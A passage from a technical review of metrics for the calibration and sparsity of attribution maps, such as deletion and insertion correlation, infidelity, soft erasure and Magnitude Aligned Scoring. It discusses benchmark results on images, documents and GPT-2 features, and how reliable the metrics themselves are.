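| Mask each alone | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Restore each alone | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The two features play identical roles in both functions, but successive masking assigns the whole effect to one of them. For the product, any map with two unequal positive scores has a DC of 1 and an IC of −1, whichever feature it ranks higher. A map that scores them equally, as symmetry would suggest, has no DC or IC, because correlation is undefined when one variable is constant. With more features the results are less extreme, but the map still determines the order of masking, which influences the effects. DC therefore compares each of two maps of the same image with a different set of effects.

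*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) introduced non-cumulative (NC) variants that avoid this. DC-NC masks one region at a time and restores it before masking the next, and IC-NC starts from the blurred image and reveals one region at a time. The effect of masking or revealing a region is then the same for every map of the image. Gomez and Mouchère note that a non-cumulative version of the deletion or insertion area would be useless. Every map would produce the same class scores in a different order, so the area would be the same. DC-NC works because it compares each class score with an attribution score.

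Masking regions one at a time can also give misleading scores. If a classifier can recognise a car by either headlight, masking one headlight changes little, so both appear unimportant. This is the "0, 0" under the maximum in the table. Research on text calls the same rule "leave-one-out". *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) lists correlation with leave-one-out scores among the common tests and notes that these scores represent a token's importance only if linearity is assumed.

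The effects also depend on how an absent feature is replaced. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between using a reference value, or values drawn from a reference distribution, and averaging over the values that are plausible given the features still present. These choices agree in general only if the features are independent. Suppose that a model outputs *x*₁, that *x*₂ always equals *x*₁ in the data, and that both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For an input where both are 1, drawing absent features independently of those still present gives Shapley values of 0.5 and 0. Conditioning on the features still present gives 0.25 and 0.25, because knowing *x*₂ reveals *x*₁, so a map calibrated under one rule is badly calibrated under the other.

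Such choices also affect comparisons between methods on real images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) replaced masked pixels with either the dataset's mean value or random colours. Switching between the two changed each method's average score on a faithfulness measure, as well as the ranking of the methods. Reports of calibration results should therefore state the removal rule and the replacement value.

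### Groups of features

Masking several features together captures some of the interactions that single removal misses. The faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues masks random groups of features and correlates the sum of each group's scores with the resulting change in the model's output. It is meant to test whether the two are proportional, but in their experiments all the groups in one calculation have the same size, so it tests only for a linear relation. Adding a constant to every score then adds the same amount to every sum and leaves the correlation unchanged.

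The scores 5, 3, 2 and 1 again show the gap. If the effects 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 add up, the six possible pairs have summed scores of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 and joint effects of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the correlation between the two is 1. It falls to 0.98 over all sixteen groups of any size, including the empty one.

Mixing group sizes tests whether the scores are proportional to the effects, because a group can then be compared with the same group plus one region. If the effects add up and the correlation over all groups is 1, each added region must raise the summed score by a fixed multiple of its own effect. With groups of equal size, regions can only be swapped, so only the differences between scores have to be proportional to the differences between effects.

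Using random groups also introduces sampling error, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. A map of 49 regions has almost 14 million groups of six, and an experiment can test only a small fraction of them.

Rank correlations weaken the condition in another way, by comparing ranks instead of values. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) reports monotonicity correlation, a measure by Nguyen and Martínez. It is the Spearman correlation between the attributions of features and the variance of the prediction when those features change. For single features, any map that puts them in the right order gets the maximum, even if its scores are 100, 10, 1 and 0.

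A test that uses only ranks can still reveal bad scaling if it compares groups, because a group's summed score depends on the sizes of the individual scores. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), on attributing a language model's output to parts of its input, uses this sum to predict the effect of removing the group. Removing a group with a higher sum should reduce the probability of the output more. In the earlier four-region example, region A has an effect of 0.50, while B and C together have 0.45. The flattened map (the softmax with a coefficient of 1) ranks the individual regions correctly, but it gives A 0.32 and the pair 0.48, so it wrongly ranks the pair above A.

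Ancona and colleagues defined a much stricter property, sensitivity-*n*. An explanation has it if, for every group of *n* features, the scores sum to the change in output when that group is removed. Their correlation over random groups serves as a graded test of this property. When *n* = 1, each score must equal the effect of removing that feature alone. When *n* is the total number of features, the property is completeness.

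An explanation cannot have sensitivity-*n* for every *n* when features interact. For the product *x*₁·*x*₂, *n* = 1 requires each score to be 1, while *n* = 2 requires the scores to add up to 1.

### Why completeness is not enough

Completeness puts the scores in the units of the model's output, but it fixes only their sum, so it doesn't guarantee that they are well scaled. For a map of 49 regions, 48 of the scores could take any values, as long as the last one makes the sum correct.

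All three maps in the softmax example satisfy completeness, because the scores in each map add up to 1 and masking the whole image removes 100% of the class score. Swapping the scores of A and D in the original map would keep the same sum but give the most influential region the lowest score. If the scores are already proportional to the regions' effects, however, and those effects add up to the effect of masking the whole image, then completeness makes each score equal to its region's effect.

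When features interact, completeness can conflict with equality. Gomez and Mouchère describe XGrad-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM designed to have two properties. Each feature map's weight should equal the change in class score when that map is removed, and the contributions should account for the whole class score. The product function shows why it may be impossible to satisfy both, since removing either feature alone changes the output by 1, and these effects sum to 2 when the output is only 1. XGrad-CAM therefore minimises an objective with one term for each property, which allows some violation of both.

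### Infidelity

Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues, treats the scores as a prediction and calculates the average squared error. Shanklin and colleagues give the formula as

Infidelity = E[(φ·*I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)))²]

where φ is the list of scores, *s* is the model's output for the chosen class, *I* is a random change subtracted from the input *x*, and E is the average over many such changes. The product φ·*I* is the predicted change in output, and the rest is the actual change. A value of 0 is best.

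Because the formula multiplies the scores by *I*, each score must be the effect of changing a feature by one unit, but most attribution methods give the feature's whole contribution. In the investment model C = 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂, setting the first investment of $100,000 to zero lowers the prediction by $105,000. A score of 1.05 gives exactly this loss (1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000). The contribution of 105,000, the correct score earlier, would give a loss of $10.5 billion. To test contributions, *I* must be a list of ones and zeros marking which features are absent.

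Even with this correction, infidelity tests whether the scores equal the effects, so scores in different units do badly even if their proportions are right. In the earlier example, the effects were 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If one region is removed at a time, a map with scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 is perfectly calibrated but has an infidelity of 0.0525. A map of four zeros, which contains no information, has the same infidelity.

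Rescaling removes this dependence on units. Before the final calculation, the evaluator multiplies all the scores by the one number that makes the squared error as small as possible:

β = E[predicted change × actual change] / E[(predicted change)²]

For the doubled map, β is 0.5 and the error becomes 0. Infidelity then tests for proportionality.

| Scores | Pearson correlation | Infidelity | Infidelity after rescaling |
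|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 1 | 0.0525 | 0 |
| 5, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 8.4 | 0.0022 |
| 100, 10, 1, 0 | 0.91 | 2,504 | 0.0086 |

In this table, only the rescaled version gives 0 to both calibrated maps and a worse value to the other two. If it allowed an added constant as well as a multiplier, it would again test for a linear relation and miss the same errors as DC.

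Results still depend on how the evaluator chooses *I*. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* notes that any distribution of perturbations biases the evaluation in some way, and interprets its scores only in terms of the protocol that produced them.

### Soft erasure

Another group of measures uses the sizes of the scores to decide how much to damage each feature. The usual tests for text, by contrast, use the scores only to select tokens. Comprehensiveness removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures the drop in the predicted class's probability, while sufficiency measures the drop when only those tokens are kept. Two explanations that select the same tokens get the same result on these tests, even if they divide the credit among them differently.

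Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, replaced whole-token removal with soft erasure. If a token's attribution score is 0.7, the soft version of comprehensiveness sets each number in the token's representation to zero with probability 0.7, and the soft version of sufficiency keeps each number with probability 0.7. This leaves partly erased tokens instead of gaps, which they expected to keep the input closer to the model's training data.

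They tested whether the measures could tell real explanations from random scores, using five attribution methods and four text datasets. Soft comprehensiveness gave the real explanation the better value in 53% of comparisons, against 39% for the ordinary version. For sufficiency the figures were 46% and 35%. These are clear improvements, but the best of them is only slightly above one half. (A tie counts as a failure in this test, so values below one half do not prove that a measure is worse than guessing.)

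Soft erasure does not measure calibration, even though it uses the sizes of the scores. We can treat the four regions of the earlier example as tokens and assume, for simplicity, that the class score falls in proportion to the share of each token that disappears. The expected drop is then each token's score times its effect, summed over the tokens. This is 0.37 for the calibrated map and 0.46 for the over-sharpened one (the softmax with a coefficient of 10). Putting all the attribution on region A would raise it to 0.50, the highest possible value for scores that sum to 1. The measure therefore favours concentrating attribution on the most influential feature.

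If the scores don't have to add up to a fixed sum, giving every token a score of 1 is an even simpler way to reach the maximum. Soft comprehensiveness then deletes the whole input and soft sufficiency keeps all of it, so both take their best value. *Noiser* (2025), on attributions for large language models, adds the two together as its final faithfulness score, which can be maximised in the same way. Comparisons between methods are hard to interpret unless the evaluator normalises all scores in the same way.

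### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), by Walker and colleagues, comes closer to the definition of calibration. At each step of the insertion test, it compares the model response with the density response. The model response is the class score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and adjusted so that it never falls. The density response is the restored regions' share of the total absolute attribution. The alignment penalty is the average gap between the two responses.

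MAS insertion = average model response − average penalty

MAS deletion = average model response + average penalty

In deletion, the density response is the share of attribution that remains, and a lower result is better. The penalty is zero if each region's share of the attribution equals its share of the total effect, measured by removing regions one after another. It therefore tests whether attributions are proportional to effects.

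Walker and colleagues illustrate this with two maps of a photograph of a warplane. The map from a variant of Integrated Gradients had many small scores on irrelevant pixels, while the map from guided backpropagation was much cleaner. The noisy map had a slightly better average model response (0.992 against 0.975) but a larger penalty (0.183 against 0.067). Subtracting the penalty gives the cleaner map the higher final score, 0.908 against 0.809.

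They overlook DC and IC, which had used the sizes of the scores two years earlier, when they claim that existing perturbation tests for images consider only the order. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change DC or IC, a fault they share with the insertion and deletion areas.

Walker and colleagues state as a theorem that adding a constant to every score changes MAS. This holds for most maps, with exceptions such as a perfectly even map, where the constant alters no ratio and MAS rightly stays the same. Adding a constant can also improve a map. In the over-sharpened map, adding 0.2 to every score reduces the penalty from 0.14 to 0.05.

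The three maps from the softmax example show how differently these measures respond to bad scaling. The infidelity values are for removing one region at a time, without rescaling.

| Measure | Better if | Calibrated map | Flattened map | Over-sharpened map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion AUC | higher | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DC | higher | 1 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| Infidelity | lower | 0 | 0.016 | 0.043 |
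| Soft erasure, expected drop | higher | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| MAS insertion | higher | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

DC barely distinguishes the flattened map from the calibrated one, because a softmax with a small coefficient is nearly linear and correlation is insensitive to linear changes. MAS clearly separates both distorted maps from the calibrated one, but it cannot show whether a map is too flat or too sharp. It also combines order and scaling in one number, so a better order can offset worse scaling. The alignment penalty alone is more informative about calibration.

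Two papers use modified versions of MAS. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies it to the tokens of vision-language models, which generate text about an image. *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a variant of Integrated Gradients, excludes any image on which the model is no more confident than on the blurred version, because without a rise in confidence there is no total effect to divide into shares. These exclusions depend on the model, the image and the blur, so they do not favour any attribution method, but they can leave MAS with fewer images than the other measures in the same comparison.

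MAS works poorly for signed scores. It counts absolute attribution, so a region that lowers the class score adds to the density response as if it had raised it. Suppose three regions change the class score by 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, and their attribution scores are the same numbers. After the first region, the density response is 0.8/1.6, or 0.50. The class score rises to 0.8, then 1.3, and falls back to 1.0. *FRInGe* handles such a fall by keeping the running maximum, which is 1.3 here, so the model response after the first region is 0.8/1.3, or 0.62. The map has equality, the highest of the four levels, but still receives a penalty of about 0.10.

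## What measurements of existing methods have found

Gomez and colleagues also measured the sparsity and calibration of real saliency maps. Their 2022 benchmark uses the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011 and covers eleven kinds of map. Six of these explain the same ResNet50 network, and five of the six come from post-hoc methods, including two more relatives of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive derivatives and computes them pixel by pixel, while Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score changes without it. The sixth map, the activation map, is a baseline that takes the plain average of the last layer's feature maps, so it is the same for every class.

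The other five maps come from attention models, networks that compute saliency maps as part of making a prediction. Each model produces several maps per image, but Gomez and colleagues used only the first, which has the most influence on the decision.

| Source of the map | DAUC | IAUC | DC | IC | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.028 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.11 | 6.63 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.022 | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 8.54 |
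| Grad-CAM | 0.029 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 5.28 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.016 | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.07 | 6.73 |
| Score-CAM | 0.021 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 5.96 |
| Activation map | 0.036 | 0.22 | 0.31 | −0.09 | 4.04 |
| BR-NPA (attention) | 0.016 | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.02 | 16.02 |
| B-CNN (attention) | 0.021 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 12.74 |
| Interpretability by Parts (attention) | 0.081 | 0.48 | 0.23 | −0.04 | 6.56 |
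| ProtoTree (attention) | 0.212 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 13.75 |
| ProtoPNet (attention) | 0.296 | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 2.18 |

For the five post-hoc methods, DC ranges from 0.32 to 0.57, IC from −0.12 to −0.04, and sparsity from 5.28 to 8.54 (a mean score of 12% to 19% of the maximum). Gomez and colleagues treat the low correlations, especially the IC values near zero, as the main result. They say the correlations are low because nobody had designed these methods to be calibrated, and add that low values don't make a method unsatisfactory. That is reasonable, but readers of the methods' heatmaps still can't rely on the proportions.

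The activation map is the most useful baseline in the table because it ignores the class. It reaches a DC of 0.31, while the four relatives of Grad-CAM reach 0.32 to 0.36. Taking the class into account therefore adds at most 0.05 for these four methods, and without error intervals we cannot tell whether even that gain is real. Only RISE is clearly ahead of the baseline.

### Why DC is positive and IC is not

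The areas in the table help explain the correlations. If the class score falls to zero without ever rising, the deletion AUC is the average proportion of the image masked when each part of the score is lost. For example, if half the score is lost when 2% of the image is masked and the other half at 4%, the area is 0.03. For ResNet50 the average is between 2% and 4%, so nearly all the loss occurs while the test is masking the regions with the highest attribution scores.

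This makes a positive DC easy to get. If a few black squares anywhere are enough to ruin the classification, even a random map would have a positive DC, because its highest scores would coincide with the large early drops. The benchmark has no random maps for comparison, so we can't tell how much of a DC of 0.3 is due to the methods rather than to this effect.

Insertion has the opposite problem, because the class score recovers late. If the score rises steadily from zero, an insertion AUC between 0.16 and 0.27 means that the test had restored, on average, 73% to 84% of the image by the time the score recovered. The top-ranked regions return first, when most of the bird is still blurred and the score hardly moves. Gomez and colleagues compare the resulting IC values to those of random scores, but a late recovery can produce an IC near zero even for a map that ranks the regions well.

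The deletion areas also show that the ResNet50 maps are too diffuse to be calibrated against successive masking. RISE has a deletion AUC of 0.028. The most gradual fall in the model's output with that area is a straight line that reaches zero once 5.6% of the image is masked. A map proportional to those drops would give equal scores to that 5.6% and zero to the rest, for a sparsity of 18, and any less even fall would require a higher sparsity. RISE's actual sparsity is 6.6. The same calculation gives minimum sparsities between 14 and 31 for the six ResNet50 maps, and each minimum is at least 2.7 times the map's actual sparsity. A gentler removal rule might spread the effects over more of the image, and the maps would then not need to be so sparse.

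Among the attention models, sparser maps are not reliably better calibrated. BR-NPA has the sparsest maps and the second-highest DC in the table, but ProtoTree is almost as sparse and has a DC of only 0.17. Using only the first of several maps may also distort these figures, since that map can leave out regions that the others cover. Gomez and colleagues considered averaging the maps but decided against it because the maps don't contribute equally to the model's decision.

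### The same measures on embryo images

*Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) used DC and IC to compare nine approaches, eight of which also appear in the bird benchmark. It tested them on 100 random test images, taken by microscope, of embryos grown for fertility treatment. The networks sort each image into one of 16 stages of development. All were built on ResNet-50 and were right about 70% to 71% of the time, so differences in accuracy can't explain differences between the maps. The paper did not measure sparsity.

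| Approach | DC, birds | DC, embryos | IC, embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.57 | −0.221 | −0.077 |
| BR-NPA | 0.41 | 0.185 | −0.146 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.36 | 0.272 | −0.071 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.35 | −0.101 | 0.032 |
| Score-CAM | 0.32 | −0.123 | 0.081 |
| Activation map | 0.31 | −0.174 | 0.075 |
| B-CNN | 0.27 | −0.208 | 0.124 |
| Interpretability by Parts | 0.23 | 0.196 | −0.255 |
| Attention Branch Network | | −0.186 | 0.136 |

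RISE has the best DC on one dataset and the worst on the other. Across the eight approaches tested on both datasets, the two DC rankings are almost unrelated, with a Kendall correlation of 0.07. (Kendall's coefficient compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical.) Nearly all of the disagreement comes from RISE and Interpretability by Parts. The other six approaches keep the same order on both datasets, except that BR-NPA and Ablation-CAM swap places. This suggests that the rankings are not pure noise, although excluding two approaches after seeing the results is not a proper test.

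The reversal shows at least that a method with a good DC on one dataset may not have a good DC on another. It is weaker evidence about RISE itself, because the study used one network per approach, 100 images and no error intervals, and because the negative values are hard to reconcile with the deletion areas. RISE's deletion AUC on the embryos was 0.113, which suggests that most of the class score disappeared early, and a steady early fall should normally give a positive DC. Either the score often rose before it fell, or the calculation left out the first drop because it followed the literal formula for DC, which the embryo paper repeats.

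DC and IC also give conflicting results. Eight of the nine approaches score positive on one and negative on the other, and the Kendall correlation between the two columns is −0.44. Gomez and colleagues found similar conflicts among seven measures and sorted the measures into two groups. DC belongs with those that mask the important regions, such as the deletion AUC, and IC with those that highlight or reveal them, such as the insertion AUC. BR-NPA and Interpretability by Parts have the best average ranks in the masking group (1.67 and 2.33) and the worst in the highlighting group (8.0 and 8.5). Attention models tend to do better on the masking measures, and post-hoc methods on the highlighting measures.

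Masking and revealing measures do not always disagree. On scanned documents, Saifullah and colleagues found strong agreement between measures that remove the top-ranked features from the intact input and one that adds them to an empty input. They first searched for the replacement values that disturbed each model least, then used the same values in both directions. Gomez and colleagues masked with black but revealed from a blur, and this difference may explain part of the conflict on the embryo images.

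### Which methods give sparse explanations

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) provides more recent figures for images. The method splits a network's prediction into a separate function for each feature, and its image version produces heatmaps, which the paper compares with those of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM. For maps of a given size, the paper's sparsity formula is the Hoyer measure times a constant, so higher values mean sparser maps.

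Eigen-CAM was the sparsest method in every combination of network and dataset. In the nine combinations with reported values, it scored between 0.53 and 0.81 and averaged 0.69, while the other three methods averaged between 0.43 and 0.45. Eigen-CAM weights the feature maps by their first principal component, the pattern that accounts for the most variation in them, and doesn't use the class. The activation map in the bird benchmark doesn't use the class either, but it was the least sparse of the six ResNet50 maps. So sparsity doesn't show that a map is specific to the class it is supposed to explain.

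Sparsity didn't make Eigen-CAM more faithful. Caicedo and colleagues masked the top-ranked patches and measured the loss in class score, a test that uses only the order of the patches. A larger loss indicates a more faithful explanation. Eigen-CAM had the lowest average of the four methods, at 0.582 against 0.600 to 0.614 for the others. It came last in 10 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset and first in one, a ResNet-18 network on the small everyday photographs of CIFAR-10.

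The network and the dataset affect sparsity about as much as the method does, so a sparsity figure for Grad-CAM means little unless both are given. With the RegNetY network, Grad-CAM's sparsity was 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 on images of skin lesions, a larger difference than the average one between Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM. Each value comes from only 20 to 50 images, but all four methods were less sparse on CIFAR-10 with all three networks listed.

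For documents, Saifullah and colleagues ranked thirteen methods over 32 combinations of four models and eight datasets. On average over their complexity measures, four methods did best:

- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input
- raw attention, which uses the model's own attention weights as scores
- occlusion, which slides a window of replacement values over the input
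- feature ablation, which replaces one group of features at a time

KernelSHAP, which approximates SHAP using random subsets of features, did much worse than all the other methods. LIME's rank is partly due to a setting, a penalty on its linear model that pushes small coefficients towards zero.

Most of the differences between methods on the Gini index were not statistically significant, even where the average ranks were far apart. The rankings also depended on the formula, and those based on the Gini index, entropy and the share of features above a threshold correlated at only 0.54 to 0.66.

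Unlike Eigen-CAM, three of the four sparsest methods on documents (occlusion, raw attention and feature ablation) were also among the four most faithful. The fourth was Integrated Gradients, which tended to spread its scores across the whole page. A sparse explanation can thus be among the best or the worst by other measures, depending on the method that produced it.

### Scores and effects in tables and text

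With real images and documents, nobody knows the correct scores. Caicedo and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks on artificial data from a known formula:

y = |x₁| + x₂³ + e^(x₃) + sin(2x₄) + 0·x₅ + noise

Each feature's true contribution is its own term in the sum. They centred the true and estimated contributions and computed R², which is 1 only if the two are equal, a stricter condition than calibration. R² was 0.989 for NObSP, 0.966 for KernelSHAP and 0.922 for Integrated Gradients. Their mean absolute scores for the useless fifth feature were 0.009, 0.014 and 0.022, respectively.

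All three results are good, but the test used only five features and a formula with no interactions between them. It also suits NObSP, which was designed to recover such functions. A related comparison on real tabular data used pairs of examples that differed mainly in one feature, and KernelSHAP did best on most of the datasets.

On the artificial data, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfied completeness exactly, meaning that their scores added up to the network's output. NObSP's scores did not (R² of 0.975), but they came closest to the true contributions. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients also ranked highest for completeness in the document evaluation, but KernelSHAP did considerably worse than the leading methods on the other criteria. Saifullah and colleagues attribute this to the number of features. A document can have hundreds or thousands, and 200 random subsets are too few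 to estimate that many Shapley values. KernelSHAP's poor results are therefore due to the approximation and are little evidence about Shapley values themselves.

On nine real tables with 4 to 124 features, Caicedo and colleagues replaced each feature with a baseline value and compared the changes in the prediction with the features' average absolute scores. The rank correlation was between 0.95 and 1 for Integrated Gradients and between 0.76 and 1 for the other two methods. These correlations are far higher than those on bird photographs, but they compare only the order of the features, using scores averaged over many examples. For their heatmaps, Caicedo and colleagues also computed a pixel-by-pixel correlation that takes the sizes of the scores into account. It was near zero for all four methods, which they attribute to the coarseness of the maps, and they relied on patches instead.

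Methods that perturb the input have an advantage when the test perturbs it in the same way. In the document evaluation, the scores that occlusion and feature ablation gave to single features correlated much better with the effects of removing those features than other methods' scores did. For feature ablation, the test replaced the same groups with the same values as the method itself, so a near-perfect correlation follows from the definition. RISE also masks the image, which may explain its lead on the bird photographs, but this didn't help it on the embryos.

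Even the best-ranked methods can differ widely in which features they rate as most important. LayoutLMv3, one of the document models, reads the words, their positions and an image of the page. Saifullah and colleagues took the top 10% of features in each explanation on RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, and measured what share were parts of the image. The share was 18% for Integrated Gradients, 59% for occlusion and 83% for raw attention. Raw attention can't score position and layout separately, which accounts for part of the gap, but this doesn't explain the difference between the other two methods, which scored the same set of features.

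In text, a score sometimes needs to cover more than one token. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations that score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer spans. In its example, a fact-checking task, the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. The match between the two occurrences supports the claim, and separate scores for the two tokens cannot represent that match. A calibration test that removes one token at a time would have the same problem as with the product function, where removing either feature removes the whole effect.

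### Features inside a language model

Attribution methods can also score a model's internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. "Sparse" here describes the feature activations, not the attribution scores. They trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, then explained the classifiers with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method. To measure each feature's effect, they changed its activation inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

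The size of the attribution scores was only weakly related to the size of the effects. Over 116 features, the rank correlation was 0.28 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients with the more flexible of two classifiers, and 0.26 with the linear one. No attribution method predicted the direction of the effect better than chance. The methods agreed with each other much more closely (0.42 to 0.80), so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

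Those figures use scores averaged over many sentences. For single sentences, counting only the features active in them, SHAP's correlation with the size of the effect was 0.20 for the linear classifier and 0.08 for the other, compared with 0.37 for averaged scores on that second classifier. Single-sentence scores predicted the direction of the effect better than averaged scores did, though still weakly (0.14 and 0.09).

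A serious limitation of this design is that the scores explain the classifier, while the effects come from GPT-2's own output. SHAP could be perfectly calibrated for the classifier and still correlate poorly with those effects if GPT-2 uses the same features differently. The low correlations are therefore good evidence against using such scores as a guide to the language model, but much weaker evidence against SHAP.

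Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what caused the change in sentiment. They either added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only emotional word. They then checked whether high scores picked out the features whose activation had changed. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions. A likely reason for the lower result on deletions is that the feature for a deleted word is no longer active in the edited sentence, so the method has little left to score.

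Direction also matters in the image studies, but on the bird photographs removal gave positive correlations and restoration gave values near zero. These results are not directly comparable with the GPT-2 results, because the GPT-2 test measures only whether a method can find the features that changed.

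## How reliable the measures themselves are

RISE had the best DC on the bird photographs and the worst on the embryos. The maps, the networks or the measure could be at fault. Researchers can't find out which by comparing the maps with a correct explanation, because none is available for a real network, so they test the measures indirectly. A good measure should rank explanation methods similarly on different images, agree with other measures of the same property, and give poor scores to dummy maps that contain no information about the model.

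### Treating images as judges

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* introduced this approach in 2019, using statistics from psychological testing. The measure ranks the explanation methods separately for each image, and the statistics show how well those rankings agree. Agreement is necessary for a measure to be valid but doesn't prove that it is, since a bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much is also consistent. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also draws on psychological testing in its scheme for checking such measures.

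Krippendorff's alpha expresses the agreement as one number:

Alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. For example, suppose three methods are ranked A, B, C on one image and A, C, B on another. Their ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, so the mean squared difference is 0.67. The mean squared difference between two ranks drawn at random from all six is 1.6, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/1.6, or 0.58. With many images and no ties, alpha is almost exactly the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two images.

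The 2019 tests used a small convolutional network, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector as a dummy method. Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in these tests was 0.48, for a deletion measure that averages the drop in class score over the first 100 pixels removed. That value fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which usually ranked near the bottom and so made the rankings look more consistent.

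The second measure was effectively DC-NC for single pixels. Its alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.18, depending on the replacement value and whether the edge detector was included. These low values are a concern for calibration measures, but a single pixel rarely affects the output much, and the test sampled only 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image. Larger regions may give more consistent results.

A low alpha matters most to someone choosing an explanation for one particular image. Averages over many images can still be stable. In psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over *N* judges from their average correlation *r*:

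Reliability of the average = *Nr* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is only 0.04, averaging over 100 images gives a reliability of 0.81, and averaging over 10,000 gives 0.998. A benchmark can therefore give repeatable results for one model and dataset even if its measure is almost useless for a single image.

Repeatable results can still be wrong. Another version of the deletion test removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and counts a slow fall in the class score as good. The edge detector was one of the two best performers on this version, although it doesn't use the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* suggests that this is because edge detectors give low scores to large patches of even colour, and replacing these with the dataset's mean colour removes little information.

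### Sparsity measures pass most of the checks

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 measures by applying them to maps from nine explanation methods and to three dummy maps. The dummies were random numbers, the edges found by a Sobel filter, and a broad Gaussian blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 images from ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and VGG-16 networks, and 2,000 from CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50. For each measure, they averaged the results over the images and ranked the 12 kinds of map.

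The Gini index and entropy ranked the twelve maps almost identically. Of the 66 pairs of maps, they ordered one differently for ResNet-50 on ImageNet (Kendall correlation 0.97), none for VGG-16 (1.0) and two on CIFAR-10 (0.94).

This agreement is much closer than the 0.54 to 0.66 that Saifullah and colleagues found on documents in 2026. One likely reason is that the 12 maps range from scattered pixels to a broad blob, so few pairs are close enough for the choice of formula to matter. Another is that the documents differed in their number of features, which affects entropy more than the Gini index. The 2026 range also includes a third measure, the share of features above a threshold. Stassin and colleagues also tested a threshold count, under the name "effective complexity", and it did not agree with either of the other measures closely enough for them to call it redundant.

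The broad Gaussian blob ranked poorly on sparsity with every network and dataset, as it should. Stassin and colleagues set no expected rank for the random map, but its sparsity can be calculated from the formulas. If many scores are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, their Gini index is 1/3 and their maximum over mean is 2. ProtoPNet's sparsity of 2.18 in the bird benchmark is barely above the 2 expected from random scores.

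Sparsity measures computed from the attribution map alone also avoid the problems in the rest of this section, because computing them doesn't require running the model on altered images.

### Dummy maps that look faithful

Six of the 14 measures assess faithfulness, and these did much worse. No pair of them agreed significantly on all the networks and datasets. Two of the six correlate attribution scores with changes in the class score, and are therefore the most similar to DC. Their rankings correlated at 0.82 and 0.73 on the two ImageNet networks, but not significantly on CIFAR-10.

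None of the six measures consistently ranked all three dummies poorly. Two deletion measures ranked the random map well with ResNet-50. Another measure checks whether the class score rises steadily as features return in increasing order of importance. It ranked the Gaussian blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

A good rank for a dummy doesn't always mean the measure is flawed. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a central blob may cover much of what the network uses. This doesn't explain why random numbers rank well. A more likely explanation is that deleting pixels in random order covers the image with specks, which disrupt the network's output wherever they fall.

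Stassin and colleagues also varied the baseline used for removed pixels, trying black, white and two kinds of random value, and compared the rankings that each measure produced. Only one faithfulness measure, which removes square patches, was consistently stable, with correlations above 0.85. For two others, including one that removes individual pixels, some correlations were below 0.2. The baseline also affected how much the measures agreed with each other. One pair had a correlation of −0.67 with white pixels and −0.01 with one of the random baselines.

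They recommend testing with several baselines, which is sensible for DC and IC too. The patch measure's stability is mildly encouraging for DC and IC, which also alter whole regions. However, the patch measure uses the attribution scores only to order the patches, while a correlation also depends on the exact size of each change in the class score.

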